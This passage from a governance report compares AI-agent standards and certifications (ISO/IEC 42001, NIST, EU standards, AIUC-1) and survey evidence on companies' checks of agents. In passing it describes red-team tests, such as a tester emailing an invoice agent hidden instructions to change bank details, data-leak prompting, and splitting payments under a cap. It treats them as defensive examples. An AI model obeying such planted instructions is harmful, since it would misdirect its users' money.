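| Cost and public access | CHF 225 for the text, plus the audit | Free | Summaries are usually free; Forrester's full report is for clients, and advice costs extra |

The row on testing has the same weakness in every column, which *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares to asking whether a car has brakes instead of measuring its stopping distance. The company has to decide what test result is good enough, and it may also choose the test conditions.

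The choice of test can change the result. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) takes one risk that appears in seven frameworks, the leaking of personal data, and uses published results for an early version of GPT-4 to show how it can be tested. When the model had other people's email addresses in its context and was asked for one, it revealed them in 0% of trials. That rose to 51% after the tester showed it one example of such a leak, and to 84% after three. A company that ran only the first test could truthfully report that it had tested for leaks and found none. The model is old, but the problem applies to any requirement that names a risk without specifying the test. Galdon Clavell and colleagues work for a firm that sells AI audits, and they keep most of their own pass marks private.

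### Do the standards ignore agents?

Sales material often claims that the main standards barely mention agents. *An AI Agent Governance Framework for Enterprise Operations* (2026), from the IT services firm Mindcore, attributes this claim to "research through 2026" but names no study. The likely source is *The Agentic AI Governance Blind Spot*, from Zenity, a company that sells security for agents. It says the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act don't contain "a single mention of agentic AI". The same passage appears in an article of the same title in Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter. Mindcore seems to have turned this remark about the wording of three documents into a research finding.

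The closest thing to a real study is by Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who matched 70 types of AI risk to 18 frameworks. They conclude that the major regulations predate the use of AI agents, which is a more careful claim than one based on counting words.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) notes that NIST's framework doesn't define agentic AI separately. But NIST's definition of an AI system includes systems that make decisions affecting real environments, with different levels of autonomy, and NIST adds that arrangements between people and AI can range from fully manual to fully autonomous. The invoice agent fits that description. ISO/IEC 42001 takes its vocabulary from an older standard, ISO/IEC 22989, which defines an "AI agent" as an automated entity that senses its environment and acts to achieve its goals. That definition is broad enough to include a robot vacuum cleaner, so it doesn't help much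 with an agent that handles payments.

Zenity is therefore probably right about the phrase but misleading about the coverage, since both documents apply to agents. They lack detail on what makes agents different, such as tool permissions and limits on a series of actions. The absence of the word "agentic" from the standard doesn't excuse a company from assessing its invoice agent.

### What is filling the gap

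NIST has begun to write about agents directly. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) dates NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative to February 2026. A month earlier, NIST had asked the public for information on topics including hidden instructions, data poisoning and the identities agents use to log in. Mindcore says the initiative covers industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on security and identity. Mindcore doesn't expect final guidance before 2027.

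NIST is also preparing *control overlays* for AI. It publishes a large catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which US government agencies have to use. An overlay picks out the controls that matter for one kind of system and adapts them to it. NIST proposed the AI overlays in August 2025, with separate ones for single agents and for groups of agents. Assessors already have procedures for checking controls in the catalogue, so the overlays may be more useful to them than another set of principles. However, the overlays will be about security, and a daily payment limit is as much a business rule as a security control, so the finance department may still have to think of it.

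Singapore moved faster. According to Mindcore, IMDA published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026 and revised it in May after comments from more than 60 organisations. Under the framework, each agent should have an identity that others can verify, and the audit trail should show which agent acted and on whose authority. The framework is voluntary, although Mindcore calls these requirements. The framework also advises companies to set limits, before launch, on what an agent can access and how freely it can act. A limit on total payments would be a natural way to follow that advice, but the $1,000 cap alone could also satisfy it.

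OWASP, a non-profit known for its rankings of software security risks, released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that reviewers from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute examined the list, and that tool misuse and excessive privileges are the threats people report most often. Ten payments of $900 would count as tool misuse, because the agent does harm with a tool it has permission to use. OWASP doesn't issue certificates against the list. It is probably most useful during the ISO risk assessment, because a team that has read it is less likely to list only the large forged invoice as a risk.

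ISO is also adding to its own standards, though more slowly. In May 2025 it published ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing how an AI system affects people. It helps a company identify who might be harmed if a system goes wrong, such as the real supplier who doesn't get paid. *AI Agents Under EU Law* finds that this works well for one agent but badly when an agent delegates to others. If the invoice agent passes bank details to a second agent for checking, the assessment of the first may leave out the people affected by the second agent's mistakes, and the standard has no method for tracing effects from one agent to the next.

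Two more ISO documents were in draft in spring 2026. ISO/IEC 27090 covers attacks such as prompt injection. ISO/IEC 42105 covers human oversight, but it assumes that a system presents separate outputs to a person for review, which the invoice agent doesn't do below $1,000. Both are guidance, with no binding requirements that a company could fail to meet.

### Why the ISO certificate doesn't satisfy the EU

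The European standards for the AI Act will have more legal force than ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework. At the Commission's request, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards on quality management, risk management, logging and human oversight, accuracy, data, bias and cybersecurity. Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed under Article 40 to comply with the requirements it covers.

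ISO/IEC 42001 has no such citation, although it is now a European standard in the ordinary sense. CEN approved it without changes on 13 March 2026, and national standards bodies had until September to adopt it, according to the European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). A salesperson could truthfully call it a "European standard on AI management" and still mislead a customer. Dhiman calls it a category error to treat the certificate as evidence of compliance with the law, and warns that doing so could create liability.

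The content differs as well as the legal status. According to the European committee's newsletter, quoted in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, ISO/IEC 42001 "does not cover all quality management requirements of the AI Act". A separate draft, prEN 18286, is meant to cover them. The paper attributes the difference to ISO/IEC 42001 dealing with risk to the organisation and the European draft with risk to people outside it, but this contrast is too sharp because clause 6 of the ISO standard also requires an assessment of effects on individuals and society. However, the AI Act regulates particular systems and their intended purposes, so an organisation with a good management system can still sell an AI system that breaks the rules.

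The drafts depend heavily on one another, so a company that relies on them will have to use most of the set. Progress has been slow. The risk management draft alone drew more than 400 requests for reconsideration, according to the paper, and Dhiman notes that the standards' lateness was one stated reason for delaying the Act's high-risk duties.

The draft on cybersecurity, which covers access rights and systems that can call tools, looks the most promising for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that companies will have to enforce limits outside the model, because the model may not follow an instruction such as "do not delete files". Whether or not the law requires it, an agent that summarises email should have a connection that can read messages but not send or delete them.

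The law may not require it of the invoice agent, however. The paper finds that data protection law applies to an accounting agent that reads invoices, checks them against purchase orders and triggers payment, but that the agent is high-risk under the AI Act only if it also judges people's creditworthiness. An agent that sorts job applications is subject to the full set of high-risk duties, even if it runs on the same model with the same kinds of tools. The European standards will therefore not oblige this company to add a daily limit, even when they are finished.

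### The case for general standards

The vagueness of ISO/IEC 42001 has advantages. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works on a rival, acknowledges that the lack of detail makes the ISO family flexible and broadly usable, and that it doesn't need frequent revision. The same clauses apply to a film recommendation system from 2015, the invoice agent and whatever replaces it. A detailed checklist goes out of date much faster. When Microsoft moved its agent registry, instructions that named the old page became outdated, but the requirement to assign responsibility for an AI system didn't need to change.

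Assigning responsibility can also catch problems that technical controls miss. In PwC's example of the 87 loss-making deals, a technical control on any one agent would have missed the problem. A manager who was responsible for the result, had to measure it and had to review it each year with senior management would have had a fair chance of catching it well before the ninth month. Unlike most agent platforms, ISO/IEC 42001 requires this kind of arrangement.

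The drawback of a general standard is that its results depend on the people who apply it. A company that never thinks of split invoices may pass the same audit as one that does. But the standard also helps a careful company hold itself to its own rules. If the company writes the $2,000 daily limit into its statement of applicability, the auditor can check for it at the next visit, and anyone who wants to remove the limit has to give a reason.

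## AIUC-1, a commercial certificate for agents

AIUC-1, a private standard launched in 2025, requires outsiders to try to trick a company's AI agents at least every three months. A company can earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without such tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, wrote AIUC-1. It also runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance for certified agents, so buyers have to judge AIUC as well as its standard.

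### What the standard requires

AIUC's *Response to Consultation* reproduces the July 2026 release of AIUC-1, which has 51 active requirements in six domains. AIUC filed the response with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

| Domain | Requirements | Example | Quarterly tests by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit what data the agent can access | None |
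| Security | 10 | Prevent actions beyond the agent's authority | Prompt injection and other attacks |
| Safety | 12 | Test the agent before launch | Harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, other risks the company has listed |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls | Hallucinations, tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Name a person to approve each kind of change | None |
| Society | 2 | Prevent help with cyber attacks or weapons of mass destruction | None |

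Only six of the 51 requirements call for outside testing. Many of the others resemble items on the consultancies' lists, such as a plan for security breaches or a policy on acceptable use. In the Society domain, the core evidence is the model developer's own test results, so a vendor could meet those requirements with a document the developer wrote about its own model.

AIUC divides the controls in each requirement into "shoulds" and "mays". ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that was the first to earn the certificate, counts 130 controls, half mandatory and half optional, depending on what the agent does. For the invoice agent, the "shoulds" include transaction caps, limits on how often the agent can use a tool, and a record of every tool call. Human approval for sensitive operations and a tamper-evident log are only "mays". The whole requirement for a way to pause or stop the agent is optional,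 though AIUC gives the ability to freeze the system as an example of what the mandatory failure plans might include.

An agent could therefore hold the certificate without the human approval step that Bain, Forrester and all of the Big Four recommend. AIUC treats approval as one of several ways to control a risky action, alongside value limits and automated monitoring. That is defensible, since a software cap avoids the risk that a tired reviewer approves a payment without checking it. But a buyer who assumes that a person checks a certified agent's large payments may be wrong.

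AIUC-1 also comes closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to requiring the missing daily limit, but it doesn't require one. A cap of $1,000 per payment and a limit of 20 payments an hour would fit its wording on caps and rates but still allow ten invoices for $900 each. In the same filing, AIUC suggests that financial firms track the maximum value and speed of the transactions an agent can make. Tracking these would expose the problem, but the suggestion is advice to the Board, not a control in the standard.

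### New requirements every few months

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, says the January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added controls for voice agents. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 requirements in that version. By July there were two more, both mainly relevant to coding agents. The first requires safeguards against leaking passwords and other credentials, such as keeping them out of generated code. The second requires safeguards that steer the agent towards secure code, such as checking that a software package exists before writing code that uses it.

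Adding them makes sense because many people outside software teams who use coding agents won't notice a password in the code. Lovable's *Setting the standard for agentic development* (2026), written with AIUC, describes such people using its coding agent to build and launch working applications. Lovable sells the agent, so it knows the problem well and also gains from a certificate that reassures its customers.

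Because revisions are so frequent, certificates issued six months apart may cover different requirements. A buyer needs to know which release applied but may not be able to tell from the public record. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026) gives the version only as "v1.0", which doesn't identify a quarter.

### One control, from requirement to evidence

AIUC's filing includes a worked example similar to the invoice agent, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The control is meant to ensure that the agent uses only approved tools, within limits tied to its identity and job.

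The company first has to show that the control exists. Under requirement D003, on unsafe tool calls, it provides the settings that authorise and check each call, the rate or transaction limits, and records of past calls. Under D004, an outside tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, open restricted data or make decisions outside its job. For example, the tester might send the invoice agent an email with instructions to change a supplier's bank details.

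The evidence for D004 is the tester's report, which is much better than a signed access review. *Third-party testing of tool calls*, a copy of this part of the standard on another company's site, myctrl.tools, lists the test as mandatory and requires the report to include the risks tested, the method, the findings and a schedule for fixing problems.

However, neither text sets a pass mark. Suppose the agent sent money to the wrong account in 3% of attempts. A report that disclosed this, with a dated plan to fix it, would contain everything on the list. AIUC may well refuse a certificate, but the requirement doesn't specify a failure rate at which it would. In AIUC's example, the report should include its own acceptance criteria, and the financial institution that uses the agent decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which it can do only if it sees the report.

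### Who does what

The vendor first decides which agent to put forward. Schellman says a vendor with several agents typically starts with the riskiest, and that most assessments take four to eight weeks. AIUC's own staff carry out an initial gap assessment and then work on closing the gaps. An auditor checks the controls and AIUC tests the agent. AIUC then reviews the results and issues the certificate. Fin, a company with a certified customer service agent, says in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate lasts 12 months but stays valid only if testing continues at least every three months.

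Schellman became the first authorised auditor in February 2026 and describes its role as collecting evidence, writing reports and giving guidance on certification (Schellman, 2026). BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers the same kind of audit, covering governance, policies, processes and operational controls. A newer auditor, the accounting firm Sensiba, says that auditors must review production code, configuration and logs. Auditors who do this thoroughly could find a payment cap that someone has left in test mode.

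AIUC helps vendors close the gaps and also decides whether they pass, which is awkward. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certifiers of management systems from consulting on the systems they certify. AIUC also accredits its own auditors, whereas outside bodies vet accredited ISO certifiers.

AIUC does have outside input. Sensiba says that more than 250 security chiefs and other security leaders from large companies back the standard. Many of their employers presumably buy agents and would suffer if the standard were lax. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 AIUC also announced a partnership with the AICPA, the American accountants' institute that governs SOC 2. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) says the result combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1. The partnership gives AIUC-1 the support of an established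 profession but doesn't in itself separate AIUC's testing from its insurance business.

### What UiPath's certificate covers

UiPath, which sells software that automates office work, appeared in the public registry as certified in February 2026. UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification* names three products that testers examined: IXP, which extracts information from documents; Agents; and an assistant called Autopilot. The testers used more than 2,000 scenarios. Schellman, which had also audited UiPath for ISO/IEC 42001, audited the policies and safeguards. UiPath is also a "Founding Technical Contributor" to AIUC-1, so it contributes to the standard it has to meet.

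UiPath doesn't say how many scenarios its products failed, how the scenarios were divided among the three products, or how many times the testers repeated each one. The registry entry contains only a description of the company and the standard, a version number and a date. It doesn't name the certified products.

Two thousand scenarios is a lot of testing, but the number means little without the results. At a 1% failure rate, about 20 attacks would have worked, and UiPath could have fixed the flaws and published the same announcement. Even if an agent passes 2,000 independent tests, the usual statistical rule only puts its true failure rate below about 3 ÷ 2,000, with 95% confidence. That is 0.15%, or one failure in about 670 attempts. The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of what the agent will face, but a fraudster will keep using whichever trick works.

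Customers may be able to learn more privately. The coding company Cursor provides its certificates and reports on request, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies. But outsiders can't work out what share of applicants pass, because a vendor that fails has no reason to announce it. Mindgard also found no published procedure for handling a failed quarterly test, such as how long a vendor has to fix the problem before losing its certificate.

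Certified firms often announce that they are the first of their kind to earn the certificate. UiPath claims to be the first certified enterprise automation platform, and Recraft (2025) the first certified image generation company. Bramwell (2026) reports in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* that BlackLine became the first certified "agentic financial operations platform" in November. BlackLine's claim might persuade a finance manager looking for an invoice agent.

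UiPath tells customers that its ISO and AIUC-1 certificates together create "complete confidence". But AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certification shouldn't imply a guarantee of safety, and that a provider's certificate doesn't show whether a customer has set up the product properly.

### The critics and AIUC's reply

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser raises three objections. The first is that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which tools and data the certificate covers. AIUC proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board in July, but the requirements and controls it attached don't contain one. For example, a vendor could certify an agent that answers questions about invoices and sell it alongside an uncertified agent that pays them.

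Zeltser also objects that vendors choose their own auditors, who compete for repeat business. AIUC controls the technical tests, which reduces this problem because a vendor can't shop around for an easier tester.

The third objection, which Zeltser considers the most important, is that this control gives AIUC conflicts of interest. AIUC earns money from a product that is easier to sell if vendors pass. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which earn their fees from the issuers whose debt they grade and gave many risky bonds overly generous grades in the years before the 2008 crash. According to Zeltser, the security researcher Zack Korman goes further and argues that AIUC's combination of roles creates a conflict at every step.

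AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, because losses on certified agents would fall directly on AIUC. This is a good argument in principle, and rating agencies had no comparable stake in the bonds they rated. Neely (2026) argues more broadly in *AIUC $40m* that an underwriter who prices an agent's failures will change companies' behaviour faster than a framework can.

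The details of the insurance weaken the reply. Mindgard, citing media reports, says AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. It designs the policies, sets the price and earns commission, while a partner insurer pays the claims. Part of the commission may depend on how low the claims are. Suppose a policy costs $100,000 a year, and AIUC earns $20,000 plus a $5,000 bonus if claims stay low. If the agent then causes a $2 million loss that the policy covers, the insurer pays $2 million and AIUC loses its $5,000 bonus. These figures are invented, but AIUC could pay far less than "we pay when agents fail" suggests.

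AIUC would have more to lose over time, since an insurer that kept paying large claims would probably stop working with it. That threat could be enough to keep AIUC honest in its testing, but it would take several years of large claims to have much effect, and AIUC could sell a lot of certificates in the meantime. The threat also applies only to insured agents. ElevenLabs bought the first policy linked to AIUC-1, but certified vendors don't have to buy one. If an uninsured agent fails, the failure may embarrass AIUC but won't cause it an insurance loss.

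### What loss data would have to show

The founders' reply holds only if a serious failure would reduce AIUC's income by more than lenient certification increases it. To check this, an outsider would need to know the terms of AIUC's commission, its income from certificates, and the share of certified agents with insurance. It would also help to know whether AIUC has ever refused or withdrawn a certificate after a bad test or a claim.

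An insurer can profit from covering badly tested agents by charging high premiums, setting low limits or excluding the most likely losses, so its profits wouldn't show that the agents were well tested. Neely sensibly advises executives to ask what the underwriter excluded.

The loss data would also have to show that certified agents lose less than similar uncertified ones, for example per million dollars of payments. The comparison would have to account for careful companies probably being more likely to seek certification. If AIUC insures only certified agents, it may not be able to make this comparison from its own claims. The comparison would also need a lot of data. If one uncertified agent in 100 had a serious loss each year, and certification halved that rate, a study would need roughly 4,700 agents in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large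 platform might host that many agents, but their failures wouldn't be independent if they shared a model.

AIUC could do a simpler check much sooner, without an uncertified group for comparison. It has the quarterly test results and should learn of claims on the policies it arranges, so it could see whether agents that failed more scenarios later lost more money. If they did, the tests would be measuring something that matters to customers.

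No loss data of either kind appears to be public. In its filing, AIUC gives no claims figures or pass rates, but it recommends that financial firms classify incidents and near misses in a common format, including the financial loss and the control that prevented or limited it. AIUC could start by publishing its own claims in that format, with customers' names removed.

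## What surveys and field studies say companies check

Companies rarely publish test results or losses for their agents, so most figures on agent governance come from surveys. In one of the largest, ISACA (2026), an association for people who audit, secure and govern computer systems, polled more than 3,400 professionals in those fields. Of these, 56% didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Only 36% said humans approve most AI-generated actions before they happen.

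The 56% is a share of people, which may differ a lot from the share of companies. A company might have one engineer who can stop its invoice agent in a minute and 30 auditors who have never asked how. The auditors' not knowing could still matter, because the agent could start paying a fraudster while the engineer is asleep. The people polled also have jobs in which they might be expected to know. The poll covers AI in general, so some of the answers probably concern chatbots.

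ISACA sells training and credentials in AI audit, security and risk, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It released the European results together with a new credential in AI risk, according to Compare the Cloud's *ISACA launches Advanced in AI Risk credential as oversight lags AI adoption* (2026). Of the 681 European respondents, 59% didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system.

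Four other surveys include more questions about agents, and their sponsors also sell related products or services. The surveys are Schellman's *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (2026), Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), the McKinsey survey behind the maturity scores, and *The State of AI 2026* (2026), which the research firm Osterman carried out for the software company AvePoint.

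| Survey | Who answered | When | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA | More than 3,400 people in audit, security, privacy and similar jobs | February 2026 in Europe; full results in May | Training and credentials |
| Schellman | 525 Americans at companies with at least 500 staff and $100 million in revenue | April–May 2026 | Audits and certification |
| McKinsey | People at about 500 organisations | December 2025–January 2026 | Consulting |
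| Deloitte | 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries | August–September 2025 | Consulting and audits |
| AvePoint | 750 people in finance, healthcare and government who are responsible for data or AI | Published June 2026 | Governance software |

Some surveys mostly measure worries. Intelligibberish's *78% of Companies Would Fail an AI Governance Audit* (2026), an anonymous web article, reports that 43% of respondents to a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton named regulatory and compliance uncertainty as their top AI concern. A company may have that concern whether or not it has tested an agent. The article cites surveys, but the claim in its title would need audits to support it.

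### From inventory to incident response

The next table gives the closest available figure for each control. Schellman's figures on agents cover organisations that are at least testing agents. They come from an article on a trade website, State of AI's *Everything You've Been Told About AI Governance Slowing You Down Is Wrong* (2026).

| Control | Nearest figure |
|---|---|
| Inventory | 21.1% don't know whether staff build agents with unsanctioned tools (AvePoint) |
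| Permissions | 57% have "technical controls" for agents (State of AI) |
| Approval | 32% require review of every agent action (State of AI) |
| Testing | 56% conduct risk assessments, testing or formal audits of agents (State of AI) |
| Monitoring | 26% review selected AI decisions afterwards; 11% step in only after an alert (ISACA) |
| Shutdown | 32% believe they could halt an AI system within an hour; 7% would need longer (ISACA) |
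| Incident response | 44% have procedures for AI incidents (Schellman) |

The inventory figure doesn't show how many companies keep a register of their agents. Deloitte also interviewed 15 executives and AI leaders, one of whom had looked and found that their organisation had no clear inventory of the AI tools and models it was running.

The figures on permissions and testing are hard to use because the categories are broad. "Technical controls" could mean a daily payment limit or just a password. A company that has filled in one risk assessment counts toward the same 56% as a company that has sent its agent hundreds of forged invoices. Schellman's respondents also reported policies for agents (57%), clear roles (54%), and rules on oversight and escalation (52%). State of AI points out that fewer companies will have all five. From these percentages alone, that share could be from zero to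 52%.

In Schellman's survey, 38% of companies review only high-risk decisions, and 22% have set thresholds that trigger a review. Schellman suggests sorting agents' work into four tiers. In its example, agents process expense reports without review, but anything that touches financial systems needs approval first. Expense reports normally lead to payments, so the two rules can conflict, and a company would have to decide for itself which tier a $900 invoice belongs in. In AvePoint's survey, adding human checks was the most common response to security concerns about agents, at 54.8%.

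Few of the people who gave ISACA a shutdown time are likely to have measured it in a drill. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39% of respondents didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI. Taking an hour to shut down an agent may also be too slow. Without a daily limit, an agent that makes 20 payments an hour of $900 each could lose $18,000 before anyone stops it.

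The evidence on incident response is thin. ISACA found that 43% of respondents were confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. McKinsey reports that confidence in companies' responses has fallen, and that almost 60% of respondents whose organisations had an incident held "satisfactory or negative views" of how it was handled. But McKinsey counts "satisfactory" as a bad sign, and the figure represents only about 24 of 40 people, since only about 8% of the organisations had incidents.

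### How to read the headlines

In its full headline, Schellman claims that 74% of enterprises call themselves audit-ready and "Only 27% Actually Are". In the survey, 74% of respondents believed that their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit, and 27% described their governance programme as fully mature. Both figures are the respondents' own opinions, and the second doesn't measure whether a company would pass. A company can meet every requirement of ISO/IEC 42001 and still have many improvements to make, so the survey doesn't rule out that all of the 74% could pass.

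Schellman's *Enterprise Reality* (2026) nevertheless calls this the first measurement of the gap between confidence and maturity at such a scale. O'Bannon's *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (2026) repeated the headline verbatim for readers in the accounting trade.

The same survey contains better evidence of overconfidence. Only 57% of respondents said that their organisation had a formal AI governance policy. Even if all of them expected to pass an audit, at least 17% of the sample expected to pass without such a policy. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an AI policy, so an auditor applying it would probably fault those companies for lacking one. By the same calculation, at least 30% expected to pass without procedures for AI incidents, although some of them may use their general incident procedures instead.

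Schellman also found that 78% of organisations with mature governance run agents in production, compared with 22% of those whose governance is still developing. It concludes that governance speeds companies up. State of AI notes that the survey can't establish this, because companies with better engineers and bigger budgets may be ahead in both governance and deployment. Causation could also run the other way, since a company that already runs agents has more reason to work on governing them.

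Deloitte compares how companies govern agents now with how much they expect to use them later. It warns that only 21% of companies have a mature model for governing agents, while 74% expect to make at least moderate use of them within two years. At the time of the survey, only 23% used agents that much, and a company that has barely started with agents doesn't yet need mature governance. A more useful number would be the share with mature governance among companies that already depend on agents.

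AvePoint suggests that confidence may be a sign of risk instead of protection, but its figures for the two most confident groups don't support this. Among respondents who were "extremely confident" that they could prevent unauthorised access to data, 62% had experienced at least one such incident involving AI in the past year, compared with 72% of those who were "very confident". If anything, this points the other way, because the more confident group was less likely to have had an incident. The comparison also leaves out everyone who was less confident. Confidence would be a good sign if 90% of them had incidents, for example, but a bad one if only 40% did.

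Even the number of reported incidents depends heavily on the question. In AvePoint's survey, 88.4% of organisations reported at least one "security breach" due to AI agents within 12 months, while only 8% reported AI incidents to McKinsey. AvePoint listed seven kinds of breach, including logging too poor to support an investigation. People tend to remember more when they see a list, and many would not call poor logging a breach. AvePoint's respondents also worked in sectors that hold a lot of sensitive data. But McKinsey's figure may be too low, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

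Simple questions can also produce different answers in different samples. ISACA found that 38% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy and another 30% had a limited one. Schellman's 57% comes only from large American companies, and some of their policies might count as limited in ISACA's poll.

### What the builders of agents report

An executive who rates a whole company may know little about any particular agent. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) questioned people who build agents. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and ran a survey that included 86 systems in production or pilot use. The answers are still self-reported, but questions about how one agent works are harder to answer vaguely.

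Most of these agents had tight limits. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 16 of the 20 interviewed teams used workflows with a fixed structure. Teams mostly handled security by restricting what the agent could do. One agent wrote bug reports about live systems, but only engineers could change those systems. Some agents worked in a sealed environment, where software checked their output before it reached anything live. Others had the same access rights as the person using them. An invoice agent built this way would match invoices and prepare payments, and an employee would send the money.

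Minimal permissions and human approval are also on the consultancies' lists, but these teams seem to have used them mainly to get reliable results. When respondents were asked for their top priority in development, 38% chose technical performance, including reliability, 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. A company may therefore have strong agent controls that its governance staff would not think to mention in a survey.

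Testing was less formal. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known correct answers) and relied on user feedback, monitoring and trials comparing two versions of the agent. Of the 31 people who answered the survey question on testing, 74% (about 23 people) said that people checked the agent's output, 52% used another language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. With so few responses, the 74% figure has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points.

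All the interviewed teams that used a model as a judge also used human reviewers. On two of these teams, the model scored its confidence in each answer, and experts reviewed the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because a convincing forged invoice may get a high score. Without such checks, a company may not learn about mistakes for a long time. One team's agent prepared requests for insurance approval, and the team learned of errors only through financial losses or delays for patients. Similarly, a finance team might not learn of a misdirected payment until the real supplier complains.

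Pan and colleagues recruited many of their participants through their own contacts and events, and their funders include Amazon, Google, IBM and SAP, which all sell AI products. They recommend treating the results as evidence of how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Practices may also have changed since their study. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, found that 40% of respondents at large companies were scaling up their use of agents by mid-2026, up from 27% a year earlier. With many more agents in use, companies will find it harder to limit each agent to ten steps before a person looks at the work.

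### What developers publish and buyers take on trust

A company that buys an agent depends partly on the developer's checks. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents up to the end of 2025. It found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information on outside testing for 23. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it.

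Compliance documents were much easier to find. Of the 30 agents, 25 had at least one documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001. Breeze, an agent builder from the business software company HubSpot, is typical of the products sold to companies. HubSpot lists its certifications and says that an outside firm tried to break into the product, but it did not publish the methods or results. A buyer could add all this to a supplier file and still not know how often the agent would obey an instruction hidden in an email.

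The index also covers some of the controls in the surveys. Developers documented a way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to pause or stop four agents that act autonomously, including Breeze and IBM's watsonx. On some business platforms, customers can only stop all their agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A manager who suspects a problem with the invoice agent may hesitate to stop it if that also shuts down customer service. Twelve agents either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a usage limit.

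A developer may run tests and share the results only with customers, so missing documents don't prove that controls are missing. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents. They gave every company four weeks to correct the entries, but the developers of only four agents sent substantive comments. Developers have probably updated some of these products since, so a buyer should check the current documents.

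Buyers may check little beyond a supplier's certificate. For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and Britain whose companies use AI in their core business. Ten described having to rely on "blind faith" in other companies' compliance. Participants said even a site visit gave them no real way to confirm a supplier's governance. The interviews covered AI in general, and the researchers recruited people they already knew, so that proportion can't be generalised to all buyers.

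Some interviewees held the provider accountable for an AI system. That could create a gap with products like Breeze, because HubSpot leaves many of the safeguards on an agent to the customer. HubSpot can't foresee every way its platform will be used, and customers have no means of inspecting the model. If each assumes that the other has tested the agent for forged invoices, the test may never be done.

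McCormack and colleagues also heard that compliance checks focused more on whether documents existed than on how good they were, and that staff bonuses often depended on goals such as certification. When surveyed, a manager whose bonus depends on a certificate has a reason to say that the company would pass an audit, and may come to believe it.

### Whether the framework changes the checks

None of these surveys or studies links the framework a company adopted to the checks it runs on its agents. Schellman compares companies by how mature they consider their governance, not by whether they follow ISO/IEC 42001, NIST or no framework at all. McKinsey found that organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI averaged 2.6 on its maturity scale, against 1.8 for those without one. This comparison is partly circular if having a clear owner also raises the score, and it doesn't show whether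 the owner tested anything.

The index comes closest to showing whether frameworks change what companies check, because it records both compliance standards and safety tests for the same products. It shows that developers often publish their compliance standards without publishing safety tests. But it covers only developers. Companies that use their agents may follow different frameworks and run their own tests. A developer may also have had the same tests in place before it sought a certificate.

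A useful study would record which framework each company follows and then inspect a sample of its agents. For an invoice agent, the researchers could submit several $900 invoices and measure how long a shutdown takes, before and after the company adopts the framework. Pan and colleagues say they are working on direct audits of deployed agents, which could supply some of this evidence.

Microsoft is in a good position to collect some of the data sooner because it accepts either an independent assessment or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from its AI suppliers, so it already has two groups to compare. It could run the same tests on a few dozen agents from each group and see whether the checks behind them differ.

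## Why visible compliance can stop short of protection

Developers in the AI Agent Index often published their compliance standards but not their safety tests. Some may be deliberately overstating what they do. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) describes companies that exaggerate their AI credentials, for example by making an ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it. But sociologists have long argued that an organisation's rules can fail to produce the intended results even when nobody lies. In a recent economic model, a vendor can meet every visible requirement and still do too little to prevent harm.

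### How policies, work and results come apart

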